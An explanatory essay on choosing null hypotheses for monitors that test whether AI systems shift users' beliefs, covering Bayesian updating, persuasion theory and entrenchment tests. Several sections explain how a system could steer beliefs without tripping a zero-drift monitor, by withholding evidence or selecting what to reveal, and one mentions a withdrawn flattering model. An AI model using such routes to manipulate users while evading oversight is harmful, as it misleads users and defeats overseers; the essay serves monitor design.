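# Choosing the null hypothesis for AI-induced belief drift when the truth is disputed

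## What a belief-drift monitor tests, and what "no drift" assumes

A belief-drift monitor is a statistical check on whether conversations with an AI system change what its users believe. The people who run one ask users how likely they think a statement is to be true, before and after they talk to the system. Belief drift is the average change across users, either in the probability they give to a statement or in their support for a position. If a thousand users give, on average, a 30% chance that a food additive causes cancer before talking to an assistant and a 36% chance afterward, the drift is six percentage points.

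A six-point drift could be good, because people consult AI systems to learn things, and learning can change their minds. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark of how language models handle users' changing opinions, distinguishes users who revise a view on new evidence from users whose view shifts because the model keeps nudging them, and warns that the two look similar. It uses "drift" only for the second kind of change. For a monitor, the term has to cover both kinds, because the monitor records only the total change and someone has to infer the cause.

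That inference requires first deciding how much drift an honest system would produce. This baseline is the monitor's null hypothesis, and the monitor raises an alarm only when the data are inconsistent with it. A point null allows exactly one value of drift. An interval null allows a range, say from minus two to plus two points, and only drift outside the range counts as evidence against it. A false alarm is one that goes off when the null hypothesis is true.

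The obvious point null is zero drift. It requires no opinion about which statements are true, so a monitor could apply it to disputed topics such as tax policy or the origin of a virus. A well-known theorem also supports it, though the theorem may not apply to a monitor's situation.

### Testing while the data come in

A monitor on a deployed system may run for months, and its operators will check the results along the way. This makes ordinary significance tests unreliable, because someone who keeps checking and stops at the first significant result will eventually get one even when there is no drift. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces warnings about this practice back to the 1940s and cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more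 data.

An anytime-valid test permits constant checking by turning the test into a betting game. A fictitious sceptic starts with one dollar. Before each user's result comes in, she bets some of her money on the direction of the change, at odds that would be fair if the null hypothesis were true. With a null of zero drift, she could multiply her money by 1 + λx each time, where x is the user's change in belief and λ is her stake, both between −1 and 1. If the drift is zero, that factor averages one, and large gains are unlikely whatever her strategy, as *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) explains. By Ville's inequality, the probability under the null that her money *ever* reaches 1/α times the starting sum is at most α. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test can therefore reject the null once she has turned one dollar into twenty, which is also the example in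 *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024).

The 5% limit applies only to the null hypothesis the operators specified. If honest systems produce some drift, a test of zero drift does not give them that protection, and better statistics cannot fix this because the null itself is badly chosen. A competent bettor will then make money against an honest system too, and how soon she reaches twenty dollars depends on the size of the drift and on her bets.

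### Why a reasonable person expects no drift

The case for zero starts by treating beliefs as probabilities. A person's beliefs are calibrated if the statements she holds at 70% turn out true 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Beliefs Across Time*, Denain and Steinhardt's lecture notes on forecasting, shows that calibration restricts how beliefs can change. Suppose that every Monday a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on Friday, and every Tuesday she lowers it to 20%. It cannot rain on both 80% and 20% of Fridays, so we can tell that at least one set of forecasts is miscalibrated without checking the weather. But if she gives 50% every Monday, then moves to 60% in half the weeks and 40% in the others, she can be calibrated on both days. She could not be if she gave 55% every Monday, because her Tuesday forecasts would still average 50%.

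Now take a user who gives some statement 30%. She asks an AI system about it, and the system honestly reports which way its evidence points. The report is right 70% of the time, whether the statement is true or false, and she knows that. To see what she should believe afterwards, picture 100 statements that she holds at 30%, of which 30 are true:

- The system supports 21 of the 30 true statements and, by mistake, 21 of the 70 false ones. That makes 42 supportive reports, half of them correct. After a supportive report her belief should rise to 50%.
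- The other 58 reports are unfavourable, and 9 of those 58 statements are true all the same. After an unfavourable report her belief should fall to 15.5%.

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on evidence, and a Bayesian is someone who follows it. Before the user reads the report, she can calculate the probability she expects to hold, on average, after reading it. This is 0.42 × 50% + 0.58 × 15.5% = 30%, the same as her starting probability.

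The result does not depend on the numbers. For any report, the chance of receiving it times the belief it would produce equals the chance that the report arrives *and* the statement is true. Adding this up over all possible reports gives the chance that the statement is true, which is the starting belief. A Bayesian's expected future belief therefore equals her present belief. This rule is called the martingale property, and *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states it as "beliefs are a martingale", a term from the mathematics of fair games. As Denain and Steinhardt explain, if you thought that tomorrow's information would on average raise your probability, you should have raised it today. In the economics of persuasion, the same rule is called Bayes plausibility.

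The calculation does not imply that an honest system causes no average drift. Its 42% and 58% are the user's own probabilities of hearing each report, but the monitor's result depends on the reports users actually heard. In this example, the average later belief depends only on the share of users who receive a supportive report, and rises by about a third of a point for each extra percentage point in that share. Average drift is zero only if 42% of users receive a supportive report.

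### Honest information that moves the average

Users may start out miscalibrated. Suppose that of the 100 statements they hold at 30%, 50 are true. The system is as honest and accurate as before, and the users apply Bayes' rule without error. The system now supports 50 of the 100 statements, and the users' average belief rises from 30% to 32.8%. If only 10 of the statements were true, the average would fall to 27.2%. In both cases the drift corrects the users' beliefs, but a monitor whose null hypothesis is zero drift would count it as evidence of manipulation.

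The natural remedy is to check the users' calibration first, but that requires knowing how many of the statements they considered 30% likely turned out to be true. For statements about next Friday's weather, we can find out on Friday. Disputed questions have no answers that all sides accept, and these are the questions on which people most want a monitor. Calibration also depends on which statements are chosen. Users might be well calibrated across everything they believe and still badly calibrated on a list that a researcher compiled from known falsehoods.

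Good calibration at the start does not rule out drift either, because users can misjudge how accurate the source is. If the system is right 90% of the time on the earlier set of 100 statements, 30 of which are true, it supports 27 true statements and 7 false ones. Users who assume it is right 70% of the time expect it to support 42 statements. It supports only 34, so their average belief drops from 30% to 27.2%. This drift comes entirely from the system being more accurate than users thought.

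In *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, Molavi (2021) studies a set-up close to that of a drift monitor, in which an analyst sees the beliefs of a large number of identical people about one fixed fact, before and after each receives a separate piece of information. He proves that the average belief must stay the same only if people have correct beliefs about the distribution of the information they will get. Without that requirement, any later pattern of beliefs about a true-or-false statement is consistent with Bayes' rule, provided people initially give the statement a probability other than 0% or 100%.

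A jump from 30% to an average of 90% can be consistent with Bayesian updating. Suppose users expected a two-thirds chance of hearing a refutation that would take their belief to zero, and a one-third chance of hearing something that would leave it at 90% on average. Their expected later belief was then 30%, which matches their starting belief, as Bayesian updating requires. If the refutation never comes, their average belief rises to 90%. Molavi (2025), in *Misspecified Bayesianism*, describes the general condition as a starting belief that contains "a grain" of the average later belief, and concludes that testing for Bayesian updating may not be feasible in many settings. A monitor has an even harder problem, because users' beliefs look the same whether no refutation exists or the system withheld it.

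Real users do not follow Bayes' rule exactly. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about a question with two equally likely answers. People read too much into signals that were right less than about 64% of the time and too little into stronger ones, and they treated very weak signals as if they were twice as strong. This probably has little effect on average drift, at least for a single message. On the paper's fitted curve, people treat a 70% signal roughly as a 68% one, so the user who starts at 30% would end at 29.8% on average. The wrong starting beliefs in the examples above moved the average by more than ten times as much. The error could be larger in a long conversation made up of weak points.

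All of these problems would disappear if users were calibrated and understood their source, but another would remain. A monitor that follows a single statement measures every user's belief in the same statement, which is either true or false. In the picture with 100 statements, zero drift came from mixing 30 true statements with 70 false ones, but a thousand users who discuss the same statement are all discussing a true one or all discussing a false one. If it is true, 70% of them hear support and their average belief rises to 39.7%. If it is false, 30% hear support and the average falls to 25.9%. The user's expectation of 30% is a weighted average of these two outcomes (0.3 × 39.7% + 0.7 × 25.9%), and the monitor will only ever observe one of them. Adding users makes the estimate of that outcome more precise but does not move it toward 30%.

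*Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014) proves that this holds in general. When a statement is true, evidence raises a Bayesian's belief in it on average, unless the evidence is worthless. In the paper's example, a woman gives a 10% chance that a die is loaded towards five, and throws it once. If the die is loaded, she will most likely see another number and become slightly less suspicious, but her average belief that it is loaded rises to 10.064%. Francetich and Kreps credit the underlying result to I. J. Good, who attributed it to Alan Turing. The more ardent Bayesians they consulted objected that this was an unnatural thing to state, because someone still uncertain about the statement can't know whether that average applies. A monitor's operators have the same problem on every disputed question, because the average they observe depends on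 which answer is true, and they don't know which one is.

The result also makes Molavi's condition more precise. The users at 30% assign a 42% probability to a supportive report. The actual share of supportive reports is 70% or 30%, depending on the correct answer, so even users who reason without error fail to predict the distribution of reports that they and other users will hear.

| Situation | Users who hear support | Average belief afterwards | Drift (points) |
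|---|---|---|---|
| What the user herself expects | 42% | 30.0% | 0 |
| Many statements held at 30%, half of them true | 50% | 32.8% | +2.8 |
| Many statements, 30% true, system right 90% of the time and users assume 70% | 34% | 27.2% | −2.8 |
| One statement, true | 70% | 39.7% | +9.7 |
| One statement, false | 30% | 25.9% | −4.1 |

Each row describes an honest system and users who apply Bayes' rule correctly. The figures for a single statement may understate the drift, because they assume that every user gets a separate report with its own chance of error. Users of one AI system are likely to hear the same argument drawn from the same study. In that case, either nearly everyone moves to 50% or nearly everyone moves to 15.5%, and an honest system produces a drift of about +20 or −14.5 points.

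Pooling many different statements restores the mixture of true and false ones, which makes zero drift possible again. But pooling also requires calibrated users again, and it gives no result for any single statement, such as the one about the food additive.

### Steering that leaves the average in place

The reverse failure occurs when a system steers people without changing their average belief. The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor and a judge both start out believing there is a 30% probability that a defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction regardless. The law requires him to report the full outcome of his investigation truthfully, and the judge knows how he designed it. But he can choose whom to subpoena, which forensic tests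 to order, and what to ask an expert.

The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts only the guilty 30% if the investigation reveals everything. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for 60, of whom 30 are guilty and 30 innocent. The judge then puts the chance of guilt for each of the 60 at 50%, just enough to convict. She knows that the other 40 are innocent and acquits them. Her conviction rate is therefore 60%, double the rate under full disclosure, even though she reasons perfectly and knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

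Her average belief is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, so over many cases a monitor with a null of zero drift would detect nothing. Yet the investigation helped only the prosecutor. She is right in 70 cases out of 100, with 40 correct acquittals and 30 correct convictions, and she would have been right just as often if she had acquitted everybody.

Users of an AI system have more grounds for complaint than a judge who knows the investigation's design, and who arguably has none, since users seldom know how the system selected what it told them. The prosecutor's trick also generalizes. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that any distribution of later beliefs that averages to the starting belief can result from some choice of investigation, so a persuader has a great deal of freedom to influence beliefs while keeping average drift at zero.

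The martingale property applies to probabilities but not to decisions, so it also matters which of the two the monitor measures. A monitor that tracked the judge's support for conviction, instead of her belief in guilt, would record a rise from 0% to 60% and flag drift. But it would also flag drift in a perfectly open investigation, which raises convictions from 0% to 30%.

On a single statement, an AI system can avoid setting off the alarm just by withholding evidence. Suppose the 30% statement is true. If the system withholds the evidence for it, users stay at 30% and the monitor raises no alarm. An honest system would have moved them to 39.7% and eventually set off the alarm.

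Zero drift is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be blameless. Widening the null to an interval only partly solves this. For the user in the example, a range from −4.1 to +9.7 points would allow for honest reports of this accuracy on a single statement, whether true or false. But it would also clear a system that persuaded users to raise their belief in a false statement by nine points. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing which way beliefs should move, which requires a proxy for the truth.

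The candidate null hypotheses differ in the standard they use to judge changes in belief. An observer can supply their own probability that the statement is true, but *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) shows that observers who disagree will then expect different drift from the same honest information. The *Martingale Score* (2025) and the movement test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) check whether beliefs change in an internally consistent way, which doesn't require a known answer. Researchers can use an answer that almost all informed people share for conspiracy theories, but have had only the accepted answer of the day for the origin of COVID-19. Studies of election and policy chatbots check the claims and tactics in the conversation, whatever the conclusion. Studies with comparison groups use the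 drift of people who had no persuasive AI as the standard, and approval-based standards use the judgement of people from opposing camps. Laws and company rules use a reference answer, the answer a monitor treats as correct, chosen by a government or an AI company.

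## Why observers who disagree expect different drift from honest information

A Bayesian expects new information to leave her own belief unchanged on average, but she has no reason to expect this of someone who disagrees with her. Suppose a user gives a statement a 30% probability and an observer gives it 80%. The observer believes the statement is probably true, so she expects honest evidence to support it and raise the user's belief. Another observer, who gives the statement 10%, expects honest evidence to lower the user's belief. The observers disagree about what the evidence will turn out to be, and both can think the user reasons well.

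Kartik and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem, which they call "information validates the prior". Under this theorem, each person expects information to bring other people closer to her own prior, or starting belief. The drift she expects from an honest system therefore depends on how probable she thinks the statement is.

### The theorem

The theorem concerns a question whose possible answers lie on a scale, such as how much a policy will raise rents. An observer, A, and a user, B, both follow Bayes' rule. They start with different beliefs, each knows what the other believes, and they agree on how likely every possible report would be under each answer. Write m_A for A's starting estimate and m_B for B's, where an estimate is the average of the possible answers, weighted by the person's probabilities. B then receives a report from some source, and A predicts B's new estimate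 before knowing what the report says. The theorem has three parts:

- Direction: A expects B's estimate to move toward m_A, on average.
- Undershooting: A does not expect it to move past m_A.
- Intensity: A expects it to move further when the source is more informative.

One source is more informative than another if someone could imitate the worse source by scrambling the better one's reports, without knowing the right answer. At one extreme, a worthless source leaves B's estimate at m_B. At the other, a source that reveals the answer moves B's estimate to the truth, which A estimates to be m_A.

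The proof compares two sources by letting B hear the worse one first. Suppose A's estimate is lower than B's. After the worse report, B expects the better one to leave his estimate unchanged on average, by the martingale property. A still thinks the low answers are likelier than B does, so she expects lower reports than he does, and therefore expects his final estimate to be lower. This means she expects the better source to lower B's estimate at least as far as the worse one does. Undershooting follows from comparing any source with one that reveals the answer, since A expects even that source to bring B's estimate only as far as m_A.

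The argument needs two conditions. Higher reports must always favour higher answers over lower ones, and the ratio of B's probability to A's must rise (or fall) steadily as the answers get higher. The result about direction needs the condition on reports but only a looser ordering of the two people's beliefs. The result about undershooting needs only the condition on beliefs. The result about intensity needs both, though only the better source has to meet the condition on reports. Both conditions hold automatically if the question has just two possible answers.

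In many standard statistical models, B's new estimate is a weighted average of his old one and the report, and the weight α on the report is larger for better sources. A expects the report to equal m_A on average, so she expects B to end at

(1 − α)m_B + αm_A.

If B thinks a policy will raise rents by 2%, A thinks 6%, and α is a quarter, A expects B to end at 3%.

### The formula for a yes-or-no question

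Most statements a monitor follows are either true or false, and the expected drift for these has an exact formula. Let T be the user's average later belief if the statement is true, and F her average later belief if it is false. For the user who starts at 30% and hears a report that is right 70% of the time, T is 39.7% and F is 25.9%.

The user herself gives the statement probability p, so she expects to end at pT + (1 − p)F, which equals p by the martingale property. An observer who gives it probability q expects the user to end at qT + (1 − q)F. Subtracting one from the other gives

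expected drift = (q − p) × (T − F) = (q − p) × D.

D measures how informative the conversation is, meaning how far it separates beliefs when a statement is true from beliefs when it is false. Here it is 0.138. D is zero if the conversation reveals nothing and one if it reveals the answer. It cannot be negative for Bayesians who understand their source, because, as Francetich and Kreps proved, evidence on average raises belief in whichever answer is correct. The formula has the same form as in the linear case, with D in place of α, so the observer expects the user to move a fraction D of the way toward the observer's own belief.

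The table gives the drift that different observers expect from a user who starts at 30%, in percentage points.

| Observer's probability (q) | Report right 70% of the time (D = 0.138) | Report right 90% of the time (D = 0.60) | Answer revealed (D = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +9.7 | +41.9 | +70 |
| 80% | +6.9 | +29.9 | +50 |
| 50% | +2.8 | +12.0 | +20 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −2.8 | −12.0 | −20 |
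| 0% | −4.1 | −18.0 | −30 |

Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, prove that the difference applies to the whole distribution of the user's later belief, not only to its average. If an observer gives the statement a higher probability than the user does, then for any level, the observer considers the user's belief at least as likely to end above that level as the user does. In their example, the user is a stock market and the observer is a trader with inside knowledge that the company is sound. Before a quarterly report, the trader expects a higher price afterwards than the market expects, so he buys.

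If a monitor pools many statements that users hold at 30%, q is the share of them that are true, and the average drift should be close to the figure in the table. If it follows one statement, the formula gives only the drift to expect while the truth of the statement is uncertain. The observer who thinks the statement is 80% likely to be true forecasts a drift of +6.9 points. She will see either +9.7 or −4.1, and neither contradicts her forecast.

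### Choosing a null hypothesis means choosing q

The formula gives zero only when the conversation contains no information or q equals p. Operators who choose zero drift as the null for an informative system are therefore also choosing their users' current belief as the reference probability. If users are at 30%, the operators are assuming that 30% is right, though the choice may look neutral because nobody had to write down a number.

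Zero drift can be the wrong null hypothesis even when users are right on average. Suppose half of the users assign a statement a probability of 10%, the other half assign it 50%, and the reference probability is 30%, the average of the two. With a report that is right 70% of the time, the expected drift is +1.3 points for the low group and −3.2 for the high group. Overall drift is therefore about −1 point, because the same report moves an undecided person more than a nearly certain one. A monitor has to apply the formula separately to groups with similar starting beliefs and then average the results.

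Now suppose a system raises the average from 30% to 35%. An observer at 80% sees users learning, though rather slowly, while an observer at 10% sees them moving away from the truth and suspects manipulation. More data would not settle this, because both accept the same measurement but disagree about what an honest system would have produced. Each expects honest information to move users toward the observer's own view. The reference probability can also change over time, as it did for the origin of COVID-19, and this changes the null hypothesis.

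Operators who don't want to take a side could use an interval null. If reasonable people put the statement's probability anywhere between 10% and 80%, and D is 0.138, the expected drift from honest information ranges from −2.8 to +6.9 points. This range is right for a pool of statements of which between 10% and 80% are true. It is too narrow for a single statement, because an honest system of this accuracy would produce a drift of either −4.1 or +9.7 points, and either would trigger a false alarm. Someone has to pick the 10% and the 80%, so the argument about q becomes an argument about which opinions are reasonable. That may be easier to settle, because people who disagree about the answer can still agree that the other side's view belongs in the range.

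D is the larger difficulty. If the operators do not know how informative the conversations were, they have to allow for every value of D from zero to one, which widens the interval to −20 to +50 points. Users could then end up anywhere from 10% to 80% without contradicting the null.

### Why the drift does not reveal D

Estimating D from the data, on the theory that informative conversations move people more, would mean clearing any system that moved users toward q by any amount. With p at 30% and q at 80%, a drift of 6.9 points implies a D of 0.138, a drift of 25 points implies a D of 0.5, and every other drift between 0 and 50 points also fits some value of D.

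A manipulative system can also cause drift. If it argues for every statement, true or false, to users who assume it is right 70% of the time, their belief rises from 30% to 50% in every case. Their average later belief is the same for true statements as for false ones, so D is zero and the conversations provide no evidence about which statements are true. An observer at 80% who inferred D from the 20-point drift would get 0.4, and would rate this system as almost three times as informative as the honest one.

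Looking at individual changes instead of the average does not solve the problem. For a Bayesian who understands her source, D equals the share of her initial uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), that she expects the conversation to remove. Augenblick and colleagues note that when such a person's beliefs move, she must on average be receiving informative signals. A monitor can't draw this inference about users who may have been misled about the source, because their beliefs also move when the signals are worthless.

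The operators have to measure D on something other than the drift under test. They could use settled questions, comparing users' average later belief in true statements with their average later belief in false ones. The one-sided system would do badly on this test, since its two averages would be equal. The measurement applies to disputed questions only if the system behaves the same way on them and has equally good evidence. The evidence on disputed questions is probably weaker, which is one reason people dispute them, so a D measured on settled questions would tend to make the honest range too wide.

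### Drift past the reference probability

Some patterns of drift count against a system whatever the value of D. If the operators agree on a single reference probability q, honest information should leave users' average belief somewhere between their starting probability p and q, so movement away from q or past it is suspicious. If the reference probabilities fall on both sides of p, users could permissibly move in either direction, and only drift past the end of the range is suspicious. For example, if users start at 30% and nobody reasonable puts the statements above 80%, an average of 85% is too high for any value of D.

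This overshoot test can only detect a system that moves beliefs too far. A system that raised belief in a set of false statements from 30% to 79% would pass, as long as the operators still thought 80% was reasonable. The test also can't detect overshoot when the operators are sure of the answer, because belief can't exceed 100%.

Honest systems can also fail the test. On a single true statement, good evidence will move users' beliefs past any reference probability below 100%, so the test needs a pool of statements. It also needs users with similar starting beliefs. In the example with groups at 10% and 50%, the average belief started at the reference probability, and honest reports pushed it one percentage point past that.

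Excessive trust is probably the most serious complication for AI systems. Suppose that 30% of the statements are true, users hold each of them at 30%, and the system is right 70% of the time but users think it is right 90% of the time. Users then adjust too far in response to each report, and the upward errors outweigh the downward ones. Their average belief rises to 36%, six points above the correct figure, although every report was honest. Operators might still want to know about this, but it would justify a warning about the system's accuracy, not an accusation of manipulation.

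### Questions with several answers, and evidence with several meanings

The guarantee about direction can fail when a question has more than two possible answers. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, describe a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. The project's benefit could be 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat works harder the larger he thinks it is. He estimates 1.7. He knows that the politician is more sceptical. She gives an 85% chance to a benefit of 1, and her estimate is 1.1. She would expect a pilot study that measured the benefit fully to lower his estimate toward hers.

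So she commissions a pilot that shows only whether the benefit is exactly 1.5. If it is, the bureaucrat's estimate falls to 1.5. If it isn't, his estimate rises to 1.83, because he considers 2 much more likely than 1. The politician is 90% sure that the pilot will rule out 1.5, so she expects his estimate to average 1.8, which is further from hers than it was before the pilot. The bureaucrat understands the pilot and learns its true result. The theorem does not apply because the finding "not 1.5" is evidence for both the lowest and the highest answer over the middle one. In their model, Alonso and Câmara show that a persuader who wants to raise the estimate can find an experiment like this for almost any pair of starting beliefs, if there are at least three possible answers.

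A monitor that asks users how harmful an additive is, rather than whether it is harmful, therefore can't treat movement away from its own estimate as proof of a false report. An AI system that chooses which questions to answer could exploit this limitation.

Rephrasing everything as a yes-or-no question only partly helps, because a statement can be true in more than one way. Suppose, adapting an example from Hart and Rinott, that the food additive is harmless, causes cancer by route one, or causes cancer by route two, and that a user gives each possibility a probability of one third. A laboratory test comes back positive with probability 37.5% if the additive is harmless, 75% if it causes cancer by route one and 50% if by route two. The user's belief that the additive causes cancer starts at 66.7% and moves to 76.9% after a positive test or 54.5% after a negative one. An observer who knows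 that the additive causes cancer, but not how, expects the user's belief to average 68.5% after the test. An observer who knows that it acts by route two expects an average of 65.7%, which is a fall even though the statement is true and the test is honest. The formula (q − p) × D assumes that the observer and the user agree on the relative odds of the different ways the statement could be true, and on those of the different ways it could be false.

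It also assumes that they agree on what the evidence means, and on disputed questions they often don't. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence of a programme, but residue in every building in the country would suggest that the instruments are faulty. People who are unsure how far to trust a kind of evidence learn about its reliability and about the question at the same time, so those with different starting beliefs can draw different conclusions from it. The paper proves that an arbitrarily small amount of the right kind of doubt can be enough to keep two Bayesians from ever agreeing, even if they see the same unlimited stream of evidence and each is almost certain of finding the truth.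 Users who don't move toward a monitor's reference probability may therefore have heard excellent evidence and distrusted it.

### What people expect of each other

People design monitors and interpret their alarms, so it matters whether people's intuitions agree with the theorem. Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, tested this on about 600 Americans recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They used twelve factual statements, some neutral, such as the claim that rhino horn is made of the same protein as hair and nails, and some political, such as the claim that the United States spent more than 10% of its 2023 federal budget on foreign aid.

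One group of 201 people gave a probability for each statement, saw a computer-generated hint with a known accuracy of either 65% or 90%, and then gave a new probability. A separate group of 202 people gave their own probability for each statement and then predicted the average belief of a set of earlier participants after the hints. They learned those participants' starting belief, such as 20% or 70%, and the accuracy of the hints, but not what the hints said. A good prediction improved their chance of a $10 bonus.

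When predictors agreed with the earlier participants to within five points, they expected almost no average change, as the martingale property implies. The change they expected was not significantly different from zero for the 65% hints and was about five points for the 90% hints. When predictors disagreed with the earlier participants, they expected the 65% hints to bring those people about 12 points closer to the predictors' own view, including on the political statements. The dispute between observers at 80% and 10% is therefore likely to occur among real people, since each side expects honest information to move others toward its own view.

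They were much less accurate at predicting how far others would move. They expected the 90% hints to close the gap by only about five points more than the 65% hints. By the formula, D for someone who starts at 60% is 0.09 with the weaker hint and 0.63 with the stronger one, so the stronger hint should close about seven times as much of the gap. The hints' accuracy made a large difference to predictions only when the two sides started more than 40 points apart, and it made practically no difference on the political statements.

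A third group of 198 people helped explain why. They knew what the hint said and predicted the later belief of someone who had seen it. Perfect Bayesian updating would give a slope of 1. People's actual later beliefs had a slope of 0.59, and the predicted beliefs had a slope of 0.39. Actual beliefs bunched toward 50%, and people expected others' beliefs to bunch even more. Agranov and Detkova attribute most of the insensitivity to this. Predictors also seemed to guess which hints others would see by mixing their own starting belief with the other person's, whereas the theorem assumes they rely on their own.

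Operators who set an interval by intuition would probably make the same mistake and allow too little drift when the evidence is strong. They might then suspect a system of manipulation because it was well informed. Operators with a good estimate of D can avoid this error by calculating the interval from the formula, but real users will still depart from the formula in some cases. For example, a Bayesian who is completely certain can never change her mind, so the formula predicts no drift from users at 0% or 100%. In the experiment, people who reported complete certainty and then saw a hint against their answer averaged only 63% confidence in it afterwards.

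The participants also knew exactly how often the hints were right, whereas someone talking to a chatbot has to guess its accuracy. Molavi (2021), in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, considers it reasonable to assume that participants in laboratory experiments have this kind of knowledge, because the experimenter controls the source and can describe it.

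## Tests that need no answer key: the Martingale Score and the movement test

Two statistical tests seem to let a monitor's operators avoid choosing a reference probability. Both check only whether beliefs obey the martingale property, so operators don't need to know which statements are true.

### The Martingale Score

He, Qiu, Shirado and Sap designed the *Martingale Score* to detect what they call belief entrenchment, a tendency to update in favour of whatever one already believes. The score comes from a regression across many questions. For each question, the researchers record the starting belief b and the change in belief Δb, and then fit the line

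Δb = β₀ + β₁b.

The score is the slope, β₁. Under the martingale property, the starting belief does not help predict the change, so the slope is zero. A positive slope means beliefs spread apart, and a negative slope means they move closer together. For example, with a slope of 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% gains on average five points more than one that starts at 30%.

The score leaves out β₀, the part of the change that is the same at every starting belief. A system that raised every user's belief by six points would produce a slope of zero, so the score could supplement a measurement of drift but not replace it. Someone who ignores all evidence would also produce a slope of zero, because her beliefs never change.

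The paper applied the score to beliefs that language models stated, not to users' beliefs, and no users took part. Six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, either reasoned step by step (a method known as chain of thought) or debated a copy of themselves. A separate judge model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and gave a probability after each step. The questions came from three domains:

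- Forecasting: questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, two websites where people predict future events.
- Opinions: posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state a view and invite others to argue against it.
- Paper reviews: decisions on whether a machine-learning conference should accept a submission.

The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought setups, which covered six models, three domains and three kinds of prompt. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. These are slopes per reasoning step, so the effect could build up over a long answer. The three exceptions were all paper reviews in which the prompt told the model to argue only for its existing belief, which is odd because that prompt should have produced the most entrenchment.

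To test whether entrenchment affects accuracy, the researchers compared the slopes with Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared gap between a probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. On forecasting questions, setups with slopes further from zero had worse Brier scores. Even a chain-of-thought setup with a slope of zero, meaning no entrenchment, did only slightly better than 0.25, and one with a slope of 0.04 did worse.

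The link did not hold for paper reviews. The researchers suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as correct answers, which is plausible, since reviewers often disagree. But a disputed question is more like a paper review than a forecast, because people's judgement has to stand in for the truth. ChangeMyView has no correct answers to check against.

A model's reasoning may also reveal little about its effect on users. Before OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, the researchers ran a few tests on it. Its slope on ChangeMyView was 0.070, compared with 0.067 for a version from a week later, though the prompts differed. *BASIL* (2025) targets flattery more directly by separating a model's reasonable response to a user's opinion from extra agreement due to flattery. It also needs no answer key, but it too measures the beliefs of models rather than those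 of users.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin devised their test for people. A Bayesian who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be getting more certain. They define movement as the sum of squared changes in belief, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the current belief. Uncertainty is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

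The user who starts at 30% and reads a report that is right 70% of the time expects to end at 50% with probability 0.42 and at 15.5% with probability 0.58. Her expected movement is

0.42 × (0.50 − 0.30)² + 0.58 × (0.155 − 0.30)² = 0.029.

Her uncertainty starts at 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210. It rises to 0.250 after a supportive report and falls to 0.131 after an unfavourable one. The average is 0.181, so the expected fall is also 0.029.

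The proof is short. If a belief moves from p to p′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − p′), which averages zero whenever p′ averages p. The test therefore closely resembles a test of zero drift. Among users who all start at p, the excess movement is (1 − 2p) times their drift. For users at 30% it is 0.4 times the drift, and for users at 50% it is always zero, so a system could move all of them to 75% without affecting the result.

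Augenblick and Rabin tried the test on three sets of beliefs. In a forecasting tournament, 3,408 volunteers gave 593,218 probabilities for 291 geopolitical events, and their beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty warranted. The win probabilities that the baseball website Fangraphs computes during games moved 7% too little. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved 4.6% too much, or 1.2% excluding very small trades.

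*How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) reports a much larger discrepancy in a national survey of Americans' wage expectations. Movement was more than five times the fall in uncertainty, and the paper's simulations suggest that errors in the survey answers cannot fully explain this. A monitor using this test would have flagged both the forecasters and the workers, although neither group was talking to a persuasive AI.

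### Why both tests need calibrated users

Suppose users are 90% confident in each of many statements, but only 70% of those statements are true. They consult an honest system that they know is right 90% of the time. Their average belief falls from 90% to 82.2%, and their Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.11. The movement test still finds a violation. Movement averages 0.059 while uncertainty rises by 0.003, because about a third of their beliefs drop from 90% to 50%.

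If users are just as overconfident about unlikely statements, so that 30% of the statements they consider 10% likely are true, those beliefs rise by the same 7.8 points. The Martingale Score is then −0.20. Anyone who knew the users were overconfident could have predicted both changes.

Underconfident users produce a more misleading result. Suppose 90% of the statements they consider 70% likely are true, as are 10% of those they consider 30% likely. The same honest system raises the higher beliefs and lowers the lower ones by 12 points each, for a Martingale Score of +0.60. The users are learning that they were right, but the score looks like severe entrenchment.

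The *Martingale Score* paper cites Molavi for the claim that the martingale property defines Bayesian rationality, although his theorem adds the condition about correct beliefs. Brown and Chan consider it an advantage that the movement test can expose wrong starting beliefs. This is useful to economists who study people's errors, but using the test to monitor an AI system would mean blaming the system for errors its users already had.

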